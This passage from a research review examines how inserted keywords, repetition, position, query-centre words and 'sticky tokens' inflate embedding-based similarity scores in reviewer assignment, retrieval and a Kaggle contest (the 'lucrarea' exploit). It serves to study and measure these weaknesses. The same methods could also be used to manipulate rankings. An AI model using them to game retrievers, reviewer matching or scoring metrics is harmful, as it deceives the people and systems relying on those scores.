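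The encoders handled negation poorly. Möller and colleagues took 87 sentences containing "not" and compared each with the same sentence without it. The word "not" should lower the similarity, but in the unmodified model its contribution was negative in only about 16% of cases. Pairs of opposite adjectives, as in "This house is pretty" and "This house is ugly", also rarely had a negative contribution. If the same holds for abstracts, an author could raise a paper's similarity score by mentioning a keyword, even if only to say that the paper is not about it.

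### Nouns, names and word order

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, built sentences from templates to test which kinds of word matter most. One set had 256 sentences of the form "The cat quickly vanishes." They compared all pairs and used a regression to estimate how much the cosine rose when two sentences shared a given element. The table gives this increase, measured in standard deviations of the cosine, for all-mpnet-base-v2 and for plain BERT with averaged token vectors.

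| Shared element | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Plain BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Subject noun | 2.26 | 1.27 |
| Verb | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Adverb | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Final punctuation | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Article ("a" or "the") | 0.07 | 0.37 |

Training for sentence similarity made the subject much more important and punctuation less important. Much of the effect of nouns is reasonable, since a sentence about a cat should differ from one about a planet.

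The small effect of word order is harder to defend. In sentences with a subject and an object, sharing both nouns in the same roles raised the cosine by 2.98 standard deviations. When the nouns swapped roles, as in "The cat chases the dog" and "The dog chases the cat", the cosine still rose by 2.85. Nikolaev and Padó also tested longer sentences with three verbs and three objects. Whether the two sentences had the same word in each position explained about 11% of the variation in cosine, while the number of nouns and verbs they shared in any position explained 65%. Mean pooling with fixed vectors would also ignore word order, so the real encoder comes close to the simplified one here.

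Position did matter for phrases attached to the subject. When Nikolaev and Padó added phrases such as "whose photo was in the papers" to the subject, sharing the whole phrase raised the cosine by 1.01 standard deviations, less than half as much as sharing the subject and object (2.14). An attacker might therefore raise the score more by using a keyword as the subject or object of a main clause than by putting it in a modifying phrase. This may not hold for abstracts, because the test sentences were much shorter and their templates produced unnatural text.

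Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, found a similar effect with names in longer, natural texts. They took summaries of film plots, averaging about 117 words, and made 20 versions of each by replacing the names of people and countries. The plot stayed the same, so an encoder that measured only the theme would give any two versions a cosine near 1. Across 19 models, the average cosine ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, with most below 0.8. The summaries had around eight names each, so this is a larger edit than adding one keyword.

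Their opening example is more striking but less well controlled. In one story, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it, and in another, he tracks the bird and eats it. Of the 19 models, 18 scored these two stories as more similar to each other than the first story was to a retelling in which the kind character is named Jelani. But the retelling also replaced "examined" with "inspected" and "injured" with "wounded", while the contradictory story kept more of the original wording. The example therefore shows the effect of shared words in general and can't isolate the effect of the name.

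### Reading the words back out of an embedding

If individual words have so much influence, it should be possible to recover some of them from the embedding. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, did this with DPR, a dense retriever built from BERT. BERT first learned language by guessing hidden words, and the part of the network that makes these guesses turns a vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For an embedding $e$, the probability of token $i$ is

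$$P(i) = \frac{\exp\!\big(u_i \cdot g(e)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(u_j \cdot g(e)\big)} ,$$

where $u_i$ is the token's fixed starting vector and $g$ is a small learned function. Ram and colleagues fed DPR's embeddings into this part of BERT without any further training. There was no guarantee of a sensible result, because DPR's own training never used it.

The output was easy to interpret. For a question about where the Great Lakes meet the ocean, the most probable tokens included "lakes", "shore" and "ocean". Ram and colleagues then examined the tokens shared by a question and the passage that answered it, leaving out stop words. Of these, 63% were among the 20 most probable tokens for the question's embedding, and 53% were among the top 20 for the passage's. In BERT before the retrieval training, the figures were 16% and 8%. The training evidently made the encoder preserve words that questions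 and answers share.

However, these shared words are usually central to the passage, so their high rank could reflect its topic as well as its wording. The passage encoder also represents most words in a passage much more weakly than the few that questions are likely to contain. Ram and colleagues scored tokens by the reciprocal of their rank, so a token in first place scores 1 and one in fourth place scores 0.25. Shared tokens averaged 0.26, compared with 0.03 for passage tokens in general. The encoder sometimes missed even an important word, such as "michael" in a passage with that name in its title, which Ram and colleagues call "token amnesia". It might miss an inserted keyword in the same way.

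Token amnesia also harms ordinary retrieval. When Ram and colleagues added information about the words back into the embeddings, one strong retriever's accuracy on a standard set of search tasks rose from 43.1% to 44.1%. In text not written to manipulate the score, two passages that share unusual words are often about the same thing, so an encoder that gives those words a lot of weight will usually be more accurate. Keyword insertion exploits this weighting, but removing it entirely would probably make the encoder worse at search.

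Newer embedding models based on large language models seem to behave the same way. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) uses a similar method, comparing a text's embedding with the vectors that the language model uses to predict the next token. It reports that the embedding aligns with the text's key tokens, even though these models are larger than DPR and have a different architecture.

### Do crowded embeddings make a model fragile?

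Some encoders give almost every pair of texts a high cosine similarity, because their embeddings all lie in a narrow cone. Li and colleagues investigated whether such encoders are more sensitive to changes in the query. For each retriever, they averaged the cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of documents and compared this average with how much search quality fell when they altered the queries.

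Models with a higher average cosine were more sensitive to changes in individual words. On the question set MS MARCO, the correlation was 0.97 for replacing words with synonyms and 0.91 for misspellings. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.92 on Natural Questions, and a weaker 0.71 and 0.75 on HotpotQA, where they were not clearly distinguishable from chance. The average cosine also correlated (0.91) with vulnerability to the passages that Li and colleagues planted in the MS MARCO collection, but they don't report the same consistent pattern on the other two sets.

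This is a correlation across only seven models, which also differ in training data, size and design. Li and colleagues calculated 36 correlations in this part of the study, so one or two would probably pass the usual significance test by chance. The repeated results for misspellings and synonyms are harder to dismiss. But those tests changed words in queries rather than inserting keywords into documents, so they are indirect evidence about keyword insertion.

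Li and colleagues also tested whether the narrow cone causes the fragility. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a penalty for high cosines between documents. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the average cosine fell from 0.801 to 0.139 and the search results stayed as accurate, but the model did not become consistently more robust to altered queries. This may be because spreading the embeddings out changes the scale of the scores without changing which words the encoder relies on. A high average cosine may still be a useful warning sign when choosing a model.

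## Language tests: inserted words used in another sense

Because real encoders adjust each word's vector to its context, using an inserted keyword in another sense could weaken or cancel its effect. The only direct evidence is one worked example from reviewer assignment. More research exists on how well encoders separate the senses of a word.

### The gradient-clipping abstract

Hsieh and colleagues took the keywords for their gradient-clipping abstract from a paper on transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on one task to another. Three of the keywords have a different meaning in the gradient-clipping abstract than in the transfer-learning paper.

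| Word | In the reviewer's paper | In the edited abstract |
|---|---|---|
| manifold | a geometrical space (noun) | "a great deal" (adverb, used twice) |
| discrepancy | a measure of the distance between two probability distributions | a difference in training loss |
| flow | gradient flow, an optimisation method | a training pipeline |

Other inserted words, such as "learning", "labels and features" and "Gaussian", kept their original meanings. "Riemannian" and "optimum" were left out because neither had an everyday meaning that suited the abstract.

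The edits and the reviewer's choice of a single past paper together moved the reviewer from 101st place to 3rd. The effect of the three words that changed sense cannot be isolated, because the edits also included words in their original sense, and the choice of paper alone brought 30% of reviewers from rank 101 into the top three.

Hsieh and colleagues report that similarity can rise even when keywords change their meaning or part of speech, but they publish no experiment that isolates the size of this effect. Their closest test varies the number of keywords without controlling for sense. The search that suggested the words doesn't measure the effect either, because it added each word alone at the end of the abstract, where a word like "manifold" has no particular sense.

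The hand-edited attacks are slightly more informative. The editor tried up to five ways of inserting each keyword and accepted a draft only if it raised the score. Any keyword that changed sense in those abstracts therefore raised the score, at least together with the phrase containing it. Hsieh and colleagues also mention that the score sometimes depended on where a keyword went, so the surrounding text evidently matters to some extent.

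### How a word in the wrong sense could still help

The cause probably starts at the encoder's input, where "manifold" has the same vector as a noun and as an adverb, apart from differences due to position. Each layer adds context to this vector without erasing it, so part of it can last until the final layer. If it does, the final vectors for the two senses will be more alike than those for two unrelated words, and inserting the word will move the edited text's embedding closer to the target's.

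Mean pooling allows a rough estimate of this pull. Suppose the target text has $m$ tokens and one of them is the keyword, with final vector $w'$. The target's embedding $q$ then contains the term $w'/m$. If the inserted keyword has final vector $w$, its product with the target, $w \cdot q$, contains the term

$$\frac{w \cdot w'}{m} = \frac{\|w\|\,\|w'\|}{m}\cos(w, w') .$$

For vectors of a given length, the direct match between the two occurrences is proportional to the cosine between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that this cosine is 0.6 for two occurrences in the same sense, 0.4 for different senses and 0.1 for two unrelated words. A keyword in the wrong sense would then keep two thirds of the direct match, four times as much as an unrelated word. It would probably lose a larger share of its match with the target's other words, since "manifold" in the sense of "a great deal" has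 little to do with geometry.

The same cause could apply to SPECTER, because its special token collects information from the other tokens in every layer, including the early ones, where context has done little to separate a word's senses.

### How far context separates the senses

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compares the vectors of the same word in different sentences, using BERT and two other language models. Ethayarajh averaged the cosine over all pairs of a word's occurrences, then subtracted the average cosine between randomly chosen words, because almost any two words have a fairly high cosine in these models. After this subtraction, two occurrences of one word were still more alike than two different words. The similarity fell in the upper layers, which is consistent with context gradually reshaping the vectors.

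Ethayarajh also found that, after a similar correction, the best single vector for a word explained on average less than 5% of the variance in its contextual vectors, which is evidence against a large fixed component. However, the variance comes from every kind of difference in context, not only differences in sense. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most variable vectors, although they have few distinct senses. So a word's vector can change a great deal between sentences without those changes matching differences in sense.

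*WiC* (Word-in-Context; Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Each pair of sentences shares a noun or verb, such as "bed" in "the bed of the river" and "next to my bed". The simplest method computes the cosine between the word's two vectors and classifies the meanings as the same if it is above some threshold. With BERT's vectors, this method was right 65.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Averaging context-free vectors for all the words in each sentence scored 58.7%, so BERT's contextual vectors added only about 7 points.

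People scored just 80% on the same test, so some of the questions evidently have no clear answer. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *WiC is Not WSD* when they asked newer language models directly whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Many of the apparent errors were disagreements about where one sense ends and another begins. For example, a model might separate a sports club from a committee-like club when both count as organised groups in the official answer. When Zhou and colleagues supplied a list of possible senses, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 81.0% on broad distinctions and from 67.7% to 71.9% on fine ones. These models read both sentences together, so the results don't show how well separate embeddings would do, but they suggest that a low WiC score is a poor predictor of performance on a clear-cut case like "manifold".

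The other two words, "flow" and "discrepancy", are less clear-cut. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) distinguishes homonymy, where one spelling has unrelated meanings (as with "match"), from polysemy, where the senses are distinct but related (as with "school"). For most readers, "manifold" is probably close to homonymy. But a gradient flow and a training flow both involve something moving through a process, and the "discrepancy" in the reviewer's paper is a kind of difference. If "flow" and "discrepancy" raised the score, some of the rise could reflect a slight but real overlap in meaning.

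Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, used only clear homonyms, such as "coach" meaning a bus or a trainer, to avoid vague boundaries between senses. Each item has three sentences, each with a marked word. Two of the marked words share a sense, and the model passes if their vectors are closer to each other than either is to the third. Random guessing would pass a third of the time. The table gives BERT's results in English, first for the vectors of the marked words and then for the averaged vectors of the whole sentences.

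| The three marked words | Word vectors | Sentence vectors |
|---|---|---|
| "coach" (bus), "coach" (bus), "coach" (trainer) | 98% | 79% |
| "coach" (bus), "bus", "coach" (trainer) | 76% | 74% |
| Two synonyms, and a different word in the same sentence as one of them | 44% | 22% |

When all three words have the same spelling, context separates the senses almost perfectly. When spelling and meaning conflict, as in the second row, the model fails about a quarter of the time, probably, in most cases, because it treats the two uses of "coach" as more similar than "coach" and "bus". In Galician, Portuguese and Spanish, the word vectors passed this second test only 29% to 41% of the time. Shared spelling therefore has a measurable influence, although in English meaning usually has more.

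The third row is less encouraging for an attacker. Two different words in identical sentences looked more alike than two synonyms, so the surrounding sentence had more influence than the word itself. A keyword in a sentence about privacy may take on so much of that context that it keeps little of its link to geometry. Garcia's set is small, with 14 English homonyms and between 52 and 91 items per row, and the model is plain BERT without any training for similarity.

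There is very little evidence on changes in part of speech. Garcia's main results leave out items that mix parts of speech, such as a noun and a verb with the same spelling. According to a footnote, including these items raises scores by 0.24 on average, but that figure can't be right, because even if BERT had passed all 109 of the extra English items, its English score would have risen by only about 0.08. An increase would suggest that a change from noun to adverb helps the encoder tell two uses apart and so weakens the attack. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

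### Shared words in sentences with different meanings

Whole sentences can also share their words and differ in meaning. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, only some of which are paraphrases. A typical non-paraphrase pairs "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York". Leading models trained on earlier data classified fewer than 40% of the pairs correctly. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised this to 85%, so the earlier data had evidently done little to train the models to use more than shared words.

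In the single-author preprint *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) ran a stricter version of this test on 19 embedding models. Deng matched the paraphrases and non-paraphrases for word overlap, so counting shared words would not help. Each score is the chance that a random paraphrase pair ranks above a random non-paraphrase pair, and guessing gives 0.5. Most of the embedding models scored 0.55 to 0.65, and the best scored 0.70. When recent language models processed both sentences in one pass, a simple classifier on their internal vectors scored 0.90 to 0.96. The sentences therefore contained the information needed to tell the pairs apart, but cosine similarity between separate embeddings mostly failed to reflect it.

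Training on PAWS can fix this weakness. Three small encoders that Deng trained this way reached 0.87 to 0.93. But their correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity fell from around 0.88 to around 0.61, which is a large loss for a general-purpose encoder.

These results support the idea that shared words keep the cosine high when the meaning changes, but they are only indirect evidence about word sense, because in the flight example every word keeps its sense and only the order changes. Confusing the two directions would also do little harm in reviewer assignment compared with mistaking an adverb for a branch of geometry, since someone qualified to review a paper on flights from New York to Florida can presumably review one on flights from Florida to New York.

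Current models also handle some types of change better than others. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared most of the sentence's words but meant something else. Two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and one from the KaLM family, almost always placed the paraphrase closer to the original sentence when the distractor named a different entity. They did much worse when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or only a relation, such as who did what to whom.

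Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether the original token can still be read from its vector deeper in the network, by training a simple classifier to guess the token at each layer of several language models. Accuracy was very high in the first layers, lowest around the middle, and somewhat better later, before falling again near the end. Some of the word's identity therefore survives well past the input, as the proposed cause requires. But mistakes with overlapping words were also most common in the middle layers, where the token was hardest to read, so the survival of the input vector can't be the whole explanation.

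### An experiment that would settle it

None of these word-sense studies inserts a keyword into an abstract and scores the abstract's similarity to a target paper. A direct test would add one of four sentences to an unrelated abstract, then score it against a target paper that uses the keyword in its technical sense. The sentences and score changes below are invented.

| What goes in | Added sentence | Rise in cosine |
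|---|---|---|
| Same word, same sense | "The gradients lie near a manifold." | 0.020 |
| Same word, other sense | "Privacy concerns have increased manifold." | 0.010 |
| Synonym | "The gradients lie near a curved surface." | 0.012 |
| Random word | "Privacy concerns have increased abroad." | 0.004 |

Comparing the first two rows alone would be misleading, because the rest of the sentence differs as well and a sentence about gradients may be closer to the target anyway. The first and third sentences differ only in the keyword, and so do the second and fourth. The share of the word's effect that survives the change of sense is therefore

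$$r = \frac{\Delta_{\text{other}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{same}} - \Delta_{\text{synonym}}} ,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the rise in score over the unedited abstract. In the example, $r = 0.006/0.008 = 0.75$. A value near 1 would mean that the encoder responds to the spelling whatever the sense, and a value near 0 that it discounts the word once the sense is wrong. The denominator could be close to zero for a single word, so it would be safer to average the differences over many words before dividing.

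The researchers would have to choose the keywords before seeing any scores, since picking words that raise the score would exaggerate the effect. They should report unrelated senses, related senses and changes in part of speech separately. They would also need to rescore the rival reviewers. Finding good synonyms would be the hardest part. Garcia could not find one for every homonym, and "curved surface" is only a loose substitute for "manifold".

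*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) already provides a method for producing such controlled edits. It converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes the graph by a fixed rule, and generates a new sentence from the result, so researchers can test embedding models on one type of change at a time. The method would need an added rule for word sense.

A smaller version could reuse the more than 1,000 edited abstracts that Hsieh and colleagues have released with their code. Someone could mark the keywords that changed sense, replace each with an everyday equivalent (such as "increased greatly" for "increased manifold"), and recompute the scores. The drop would measure how much those words had contributed, although the attack had already selected them because they raised the score.

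## Experiments that insert preset words

An attack that searches for words keeps only those that raise the score, so its results show the effect of the best words. An ordinary related word may raise the score much less. Three studies of search systems use a simple rule to take the word from the query before anyone has seen a score. A fourth study looks for tokens that have about the same effect on almost any pair of texts. An attacker could use these tokens without knowing the target text.

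### Exact matches

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts in which annotators marked facts such as where Albert Einstein studied. A template turned each fact into a query ("Where was Albert Einstein educated?"). The two documents in a pair differ in one feature, so the difference between their scores measures that feature's effect. Each test used 250 pairs.

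To test exact wording, they used the alternative names that the dataset lists for people and places. For a query about "NYC", one document might say "NYC" and the other "New York City". All six dense retrievers gave higher scores on average to the document with the matching name. Fayyaz and colleagues report the difference as a paired t-statistic,

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference in score, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. When the query used the short name, $t$ was between 13.3 and 17.2. A t-statistic grows with the number of pairs, so it doesn't directly give the size of an effect. Dividing by $\sqrt{250}$ gives a mean difference of 0.84 to 1.09 standard deviations. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, the document with the matching name would score higher in about 80% to 86% of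 pairs.

Document length can't explain this result. The matching document in this comparison is slightly shorter, which could raise its score, but when the query used the long name, the document with the long name scored higher by an even wider margin ($t$ from 19.2 to 21.9), despite being longer.

Another test compared a document that answers the query with one that only mentions the right name. Both Dragon models, the most accurate retrievers in the study, scored the document with the answer clearly higher. The original Contriever, which was not trained on labelled search data, scored the documents without the answer higher on average. Across the models, the presence of the answer often affected scores less consistently than features such as exact wording did.

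Four of the six retrievers use the special token's vector, as SPECTER does, and two use mean pooling. The effect of exact wording appeared in both groups, so it does not depend on averaging token vectors. However, these retrievers score with the dot product of the two embeddings, without dividing by their vector lengths. Some of the differences in score could therefore come from vector length, which does not affect cosine similarity.

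### The query's words in an unrelated passage

Tamber and Lin set a harder task by editing passages unrelated to the query. For each query, they took five random passages from MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million web passages, and inserted either the whole query or only its key terms, up to three times.

The table gives the results for insertions at the start of the passage. For retrievers and re-rankers, success means the passage reaches the top five. The language-model judges grade each passage from 0 to 3, and success means a grade of at least 2.

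| Type of model | Key terms once | Key terms three times | Whole query once | Whole query three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrievers (5 models) | 0.4–5.4% | 13–32% | 0–18% | 34–47% |
| Re-rankers (4 models) | 7–28% | 32–43% | 9–37% | 43–61% |
| Language-model judges (2 models) | 0.2–2.1% | 0.2–1.0% | 0–1.4% | 0–0.6% |

The higher rates for re-rankers don't prove that they are easier to fool. The edited passage competed with the whole collection in the retriever tests, but the re-ranker tests compared it with only 100 passages that an older keyword-based method had selected.

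The judges were much more resistant, although both GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 model date from 2024. The one odd exception came when Tamber and Lin put the key terms at the end of a passage of random words. Llama 3.1 gave these passages a score of at least 2 in 22% of cases, compared with about 1% when the terms were at the start or in the middle.

GPT-4o did much worse by Tamber and Lin's standard when they added a random sentence to the start of a relevant passage. It gave these passages the top grade 53% of the time and a grade of at least 2 in 98% of cases. But these passages still answer the query, so a high grade may be fair, and the result doesn't contradict the judges' resistance to keywords.

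Passages of scrambled words were easier to promote than real ones. With the key terms inserted three times, retrievers ranked 36% to 43% of the scrambled passages in the top five. Tamber and Lin suggest that the inserted words have more influence without a coherent context. Mean pooling would have a similar effect if the vectors of scrambled words point in more directions. However, three of the four re-rankers, which don't embed the passage separately, were also easier to fool with scrambled passages, so pooling can't be the whole explanation.

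### Repetition and length

Inserting the key terms once rarely worked on a retriever, but inserting them three times often did. For the fine-tuned E5 model, the top-5 success rate rose from 0.4% to 32%.

Fayyaz and colleagues found the same pattern in their Wikipedia texts. Scores rose with the number of times a document mentioned the name in the query when documents were of similar length, and fell with length when the number of mentions was the same. In a controlled comparison, the sentence containing the answer also scored higher alone than when the rest of the article followed it. Fayyaz and colleagues think the unrelated content dilutes the embedding. This fits the pooling derivation, in which a word has less effect in a longer text.

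Their controlled test of repetition isolates its effect less well, because they added two sentences that mention the name to one document and two that don't to the other. The first document then says more about the subject of the query, so part of its higher score may be deserved. Even so, repetition had a smaller t-statistic than exact wording, early position or short length.

These findings suggest that the inserted words' share of the text matters more than their number. MS MARCO passages average about 58 words. If a query has four key terms, three copies add 12 words, or 17% of the edited passage. In a 200-word abstract they would make up only 6%, so the same insertion would probably succeed less often there than in a short passage. A reader would also notice if an author repeated a list of search terms three times.

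### One word near the centre of the query

Karmakar and colleagues added a single word, which they call the query centre. They start with a fixed vector $\mathbf{v}(q_i)$ for each of the $k$ words in the query and average them:

$$\mathbf{v}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{v}(q_i) .$$

The query centre is the vocabulary word whose vector has the highest cosine with this average. It does not have to appear in the query. The vectors come from GloVe, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. Other researchers had adjusted these vectors to bring synonyms closer together and move opposites apart. Choosing the word therefore requires no access to the model under attack.

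The attacks targeted two re-rankers, one based on BERT and the other, monoT5, based on the language model T5. Any gain in rank counted as a success. The table gives the success rates for two sets of queries from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems.

| Position of the word | BERT, 2019 | BERT, 2020 | monoT5, 2019 | monoT5, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the passage | 57% | 44% | 57% | 50% |
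| In place of the most similar word | 38% | 31% | 54% | 46% |
| Best position found | 91% | 87% | 65% | 59% |

The success rates for insertion at the start of the passage are hard to interpret without a random-word control. If an insertion changed scores at random, some passages would rise and others would fall, so a success rate not far below 50% might mean little. The average changes in rank are better evidence. With the word at the start, passages gained an average of 8.2 places on the 2019 queries and 4.2 on the 2020 queries under the BERT model. Random changes should roughly cancel out, so the word probably helps if these averages include the failed attacks, but Karmakar and colleagues don't say whether they do.

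The most vulnerable passages start far from the top, at ranks 40 to 80. Most people using a search engine would not notice a move from rank 60 to rank 47, but it could matter if a later stage of the system receives only the first 50 passages.

### Where the words go

In most of the models, early words affect the similarity score more than later ones. Fayyaz and colleagues moved the sentence containing the answer from the start of a document to later positions and kept the other sentences in order. The average score fell for all six retrievers. They cite earlier research that traced this bias to contrastive training and found that further training on MS MARCO made it worse.

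The clearest evidence on inserted keywords comes from Tamber and Lin's tests of re-rankers. The table gives top-5 success rates for unrelated passages with one copy of the key terms inserted.

| Re-ranker | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 28% | 5% | 8% |
| MonoT5-base | 23% | 5% | 3% |
| MonoT5-large | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| RankT5-base | 7% | 6% | 9% |

Inserting a single copy of the key terms almost never worked on most of the retrievers, so that test can't show which position is best for them. When scrambled passages contained the whole query, the start was the best position for four of the five retrievers. But for the version of E5 without fine-tuning, real passages with the query at the end reached the top five results 37% of the time, compared with 18% when the query was at the start.

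Karmakar and colleagues used white-box access to look for the best position in each passage. Their method starts from a loss that is large when competitors score higher than the edited passage $d$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{d' \neq d}\max\big(0,\; \beta - f(q,d) + f(q,d')\big) ,$$

where $f$ is the re-ranker's score, $d'$ runs over the other passages in the shortlist and $\beta$ is the margin by which $d$ should beat each of them. For each token of the passage, they compute how sensitive the loss is to that token's input vector:

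$$I(t_i) = \left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{e}_{t_i}}\right\|_2^2 .$$

The attack inserts the query centre at each of the 20 most sensitive positions in turn and keeps the highest-scoring version. This raised the success rate from 57% to 91% for the BERT model on the 2019 queries, but made much less difference for monoT5.

Some of this gain may come from having 20 attempts. If an insertion had a 10% chance of raising the rank at each position, independently of the others, it would succeed at one or more of the 20 positions 88% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$. Real positions are not independent, but a random word would probably still do better with 20 attempts than with one. The gradient doesn't rule out this explanation, because it measures how sensitive a position is without taking the inserted word into account. A fair control would test a random word at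 the same 20 positions.

### Several effects at once

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the features that raise scores. One document repeats the name from the query twice and adds a sentence that mentions the name but doesn't answer the query. The other contains the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and the same four after it. For a query about the publisher of the game Assassin's Creed Unity, the first document contains only the repeated name and a sentence about the game's mixed reviews, while the second names the publisher between sentences about a town in Nigeria.

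The six dense retrievers gave the document with the answer a higher score in only 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs. ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for every token, did so in 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger embedding model, in 8.0%. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a sentence with a false answer to the first document, the six retrievers scored it above the document with the true answer at least 98.8% of the time. When they gave such documents to a language model, its accuracy was 34% lower than with no document.

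These pairs are deliberately extreme. Every sentence in the first document concerns the game, while eight of the nine sentences in the second concern something else. A person asked which document is more about the game might well choose the first. The low percentages are therefore good evidence that a retriever finds answers poorly, but weaker evidence that it misjudges a text's overall subject.

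Fayyaz and colleagues also examined 60 ordinary retrieval errors, some with more than one cause. Long documents contributed to 55% of them, exact wording to 18%, repetition to 10% and position to 3%. A feature that has a strong effect in a controlled pair can still cause few errors in text that nobody has tried to manipulate.

### Sticky tokens

In these experiments the inserted words relate to the query. A sticky token doesn't need to. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, define it by its effect on the similarity of two arbitrary sentences. Let $u$ be the average cosine similarity between pairs of tokens when the encoder embeds each token as a text by itself. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are two sentences and $s_2'$ is the second sentence after the insertion of several copies of a token, the token is sticky when

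$$\big|\cos(s_1, s_2') - u\big| \le \epsilon$$

for every pair of sentences, whether the copies go at the start, at the end or in random places. The tolerance $\epsilon$ differs between models. For sentence-t5-base, an encoder with mean pooling, $u$ is about 0.8 and $\epsilon$ is 0.11.

Checking every token against every pair would take too long, so the test has four steps.

1. Discard the sentence pairs that already score above $u$.
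2. Discard the tokens that ordinary text can never produce.
3. Insert eight copies of each remaining token into five sampled pairs, and keep the 2% of tokens that raise the similarity most strongly and consistently. This step also penalises tokens that resemble the other sentence, because their effect could come from meaning.
4. Check the shortlisted tokens against the definition on all the remaining pairs.

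In sentence-t5-base, 32,097 tokens passed the second step, 642 made the shortlist and 21 passed the final check. Chen and colleagues found 868 sticky tokens across 40 model checkpoints. About 7% were special tokens, such as the end-of-text marker, and 22% contained characters outside the English alphabet. Others were ordinary words, including "carpet" and "heating" in one model.

The number per model ranged from 2 to 103 and had no consistent relation to model size. But comparisons between models are unreliable because each model's tolerance is calculated from its own shortlist. The test is also approximate. These settings classified 92% of tokens in sentence-t5-base correctly when checked against a more thorough search.

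In the pooling derivation, inserting enough copies of any word brings the score close to that word's cosine with the other text. A few copies of a sticky token are enough, and the token's cosine with almost any text is close to $u$. If $u$ is 0.8, inserting the token moves scores of both 0.7 and 0.9 towards 0.8. Attention may explain why so few copies are needed. In sentence-t5-base, sticky tokens received very high attention weights more often than random tokens did, and the difference grew in the later layers.

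The evidence that the tokens lower high scores is weaker than the evidence that they raise low ones. The first step of the test removes every pair that scores above the mean, so the 868 tokens passed without being checked for their effect on high scores. The evidence for that effect comes from plots for a few tokens and models, in which the scores of Wikipedia sentence pairs moved toward the middle value from above and below. Chen and colleagues offer the geometrical explanation as a conjecture.

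They also measured how much sticky tokens reduced performance on ordinary tasks and, unlike Karmakar and colleagues, included random tokens as a control. They added tokens equal to 10% of each text's length. On a search task with scientific claims, sentence-t5-base scored 45.8 without added tokens, 44.6 with random tokens and 26.8 with sticky ones. Other models' scores barely changed, and in some tests random tokens did more harm than sticky ones. Averaged over the main comparisons, sticky tokens lowered scores by 2.2 points more than random ones.

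Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could plant sticky tokens in harmful documents to bring them into the results for innocent queries. This seems doubtful as a general method. With many copies, an unrelated document would score near $u$, while documents that answer the query would usually score higher. In all-mpnet-base-v2, $u$ is only 0.19, so pulling scores towards it would be almost useless to an attacker. Sticky tokens would also work poorly for manipulating reviewer assignment, since they would help rival reviewers too. They are most useful when the goal is to change the score itself, as in the contest that made them known.

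### "Lucrarea" and the Kaggle contest

In a competition that ended in 2024 on Kaggle, a data science competition site, contestants received a text and a version rewritten by Gemma, a Google language model, and had to guess the prompt used for the rewrite. According to *Business Understanding*, a page of one contestant's notes, there were about 1,300 hidden examples. The organisers embedded each guess and the true prompt with sentence-t5-base and scored the guess by the cube of the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. The cube was meant to lower the overly high scores of wrong guesses, but a cosine of 0.8 still earned 0.51.

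Contestants soon noticed that vague guesses did well. *Iteration 07 pause and analysis*, from the same notes, records a score of 0.60 for guessing the same generic request to improve the text for every example. Many submissions that used a large language model to guess the actual prompts scored lower. Adding the generic request to the model's guesses raised their score from 0.61 to 0.63. Yüksel, who finished 11th, explains in *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* that such requests lie near the middle of the embeddings, so they are fairly similar to almost any prompt.

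The winner appended the same nonsense string to every guess. The string began with a few English fragments and ended with several copies of "lucrarea", a Romanian word meaning "the work". payanotty (2024), a contestant whose slides *LLM_Prompt_Recovery* reproduce part of the winner's post, reports that the string raised the score by up to 0.05. For comparison, *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* reports that one silver-medal team finished 0.059 behind the winner, with a score of 0.657.

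The Romanian word was a substitute for the end-of-text marker. According to payanotty, several copies of the marker raised the similarity when contestants ran sentence-t5-base in PyTorch, a common software library. But the organisers computed the scores with TensorFlow, another library, and the TensorFlow version did not treat the typed marker as a special token. The winner therefore searched for a string with an embedding close to the marker's, and found "lucrarea". The word also appeared at the end of a nonsense string that Yüksel built token by token. That string had a higher average similarity to a pool of prompts than any natural sentence he tried.

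A simple pull towards 0.8 would not explain the winner's gain. A contest score of 0.66 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.87, which is already above 0.8. The amount of added text makes the difference. Suppose that a guess has a cosine of 0.87 with the true prompt, and that the added string has a cosine of 0.8 with both of them. If all the vectors have length 1 and the string has weight $t$ relative to the guess, mean pooling with fixed vectors gives

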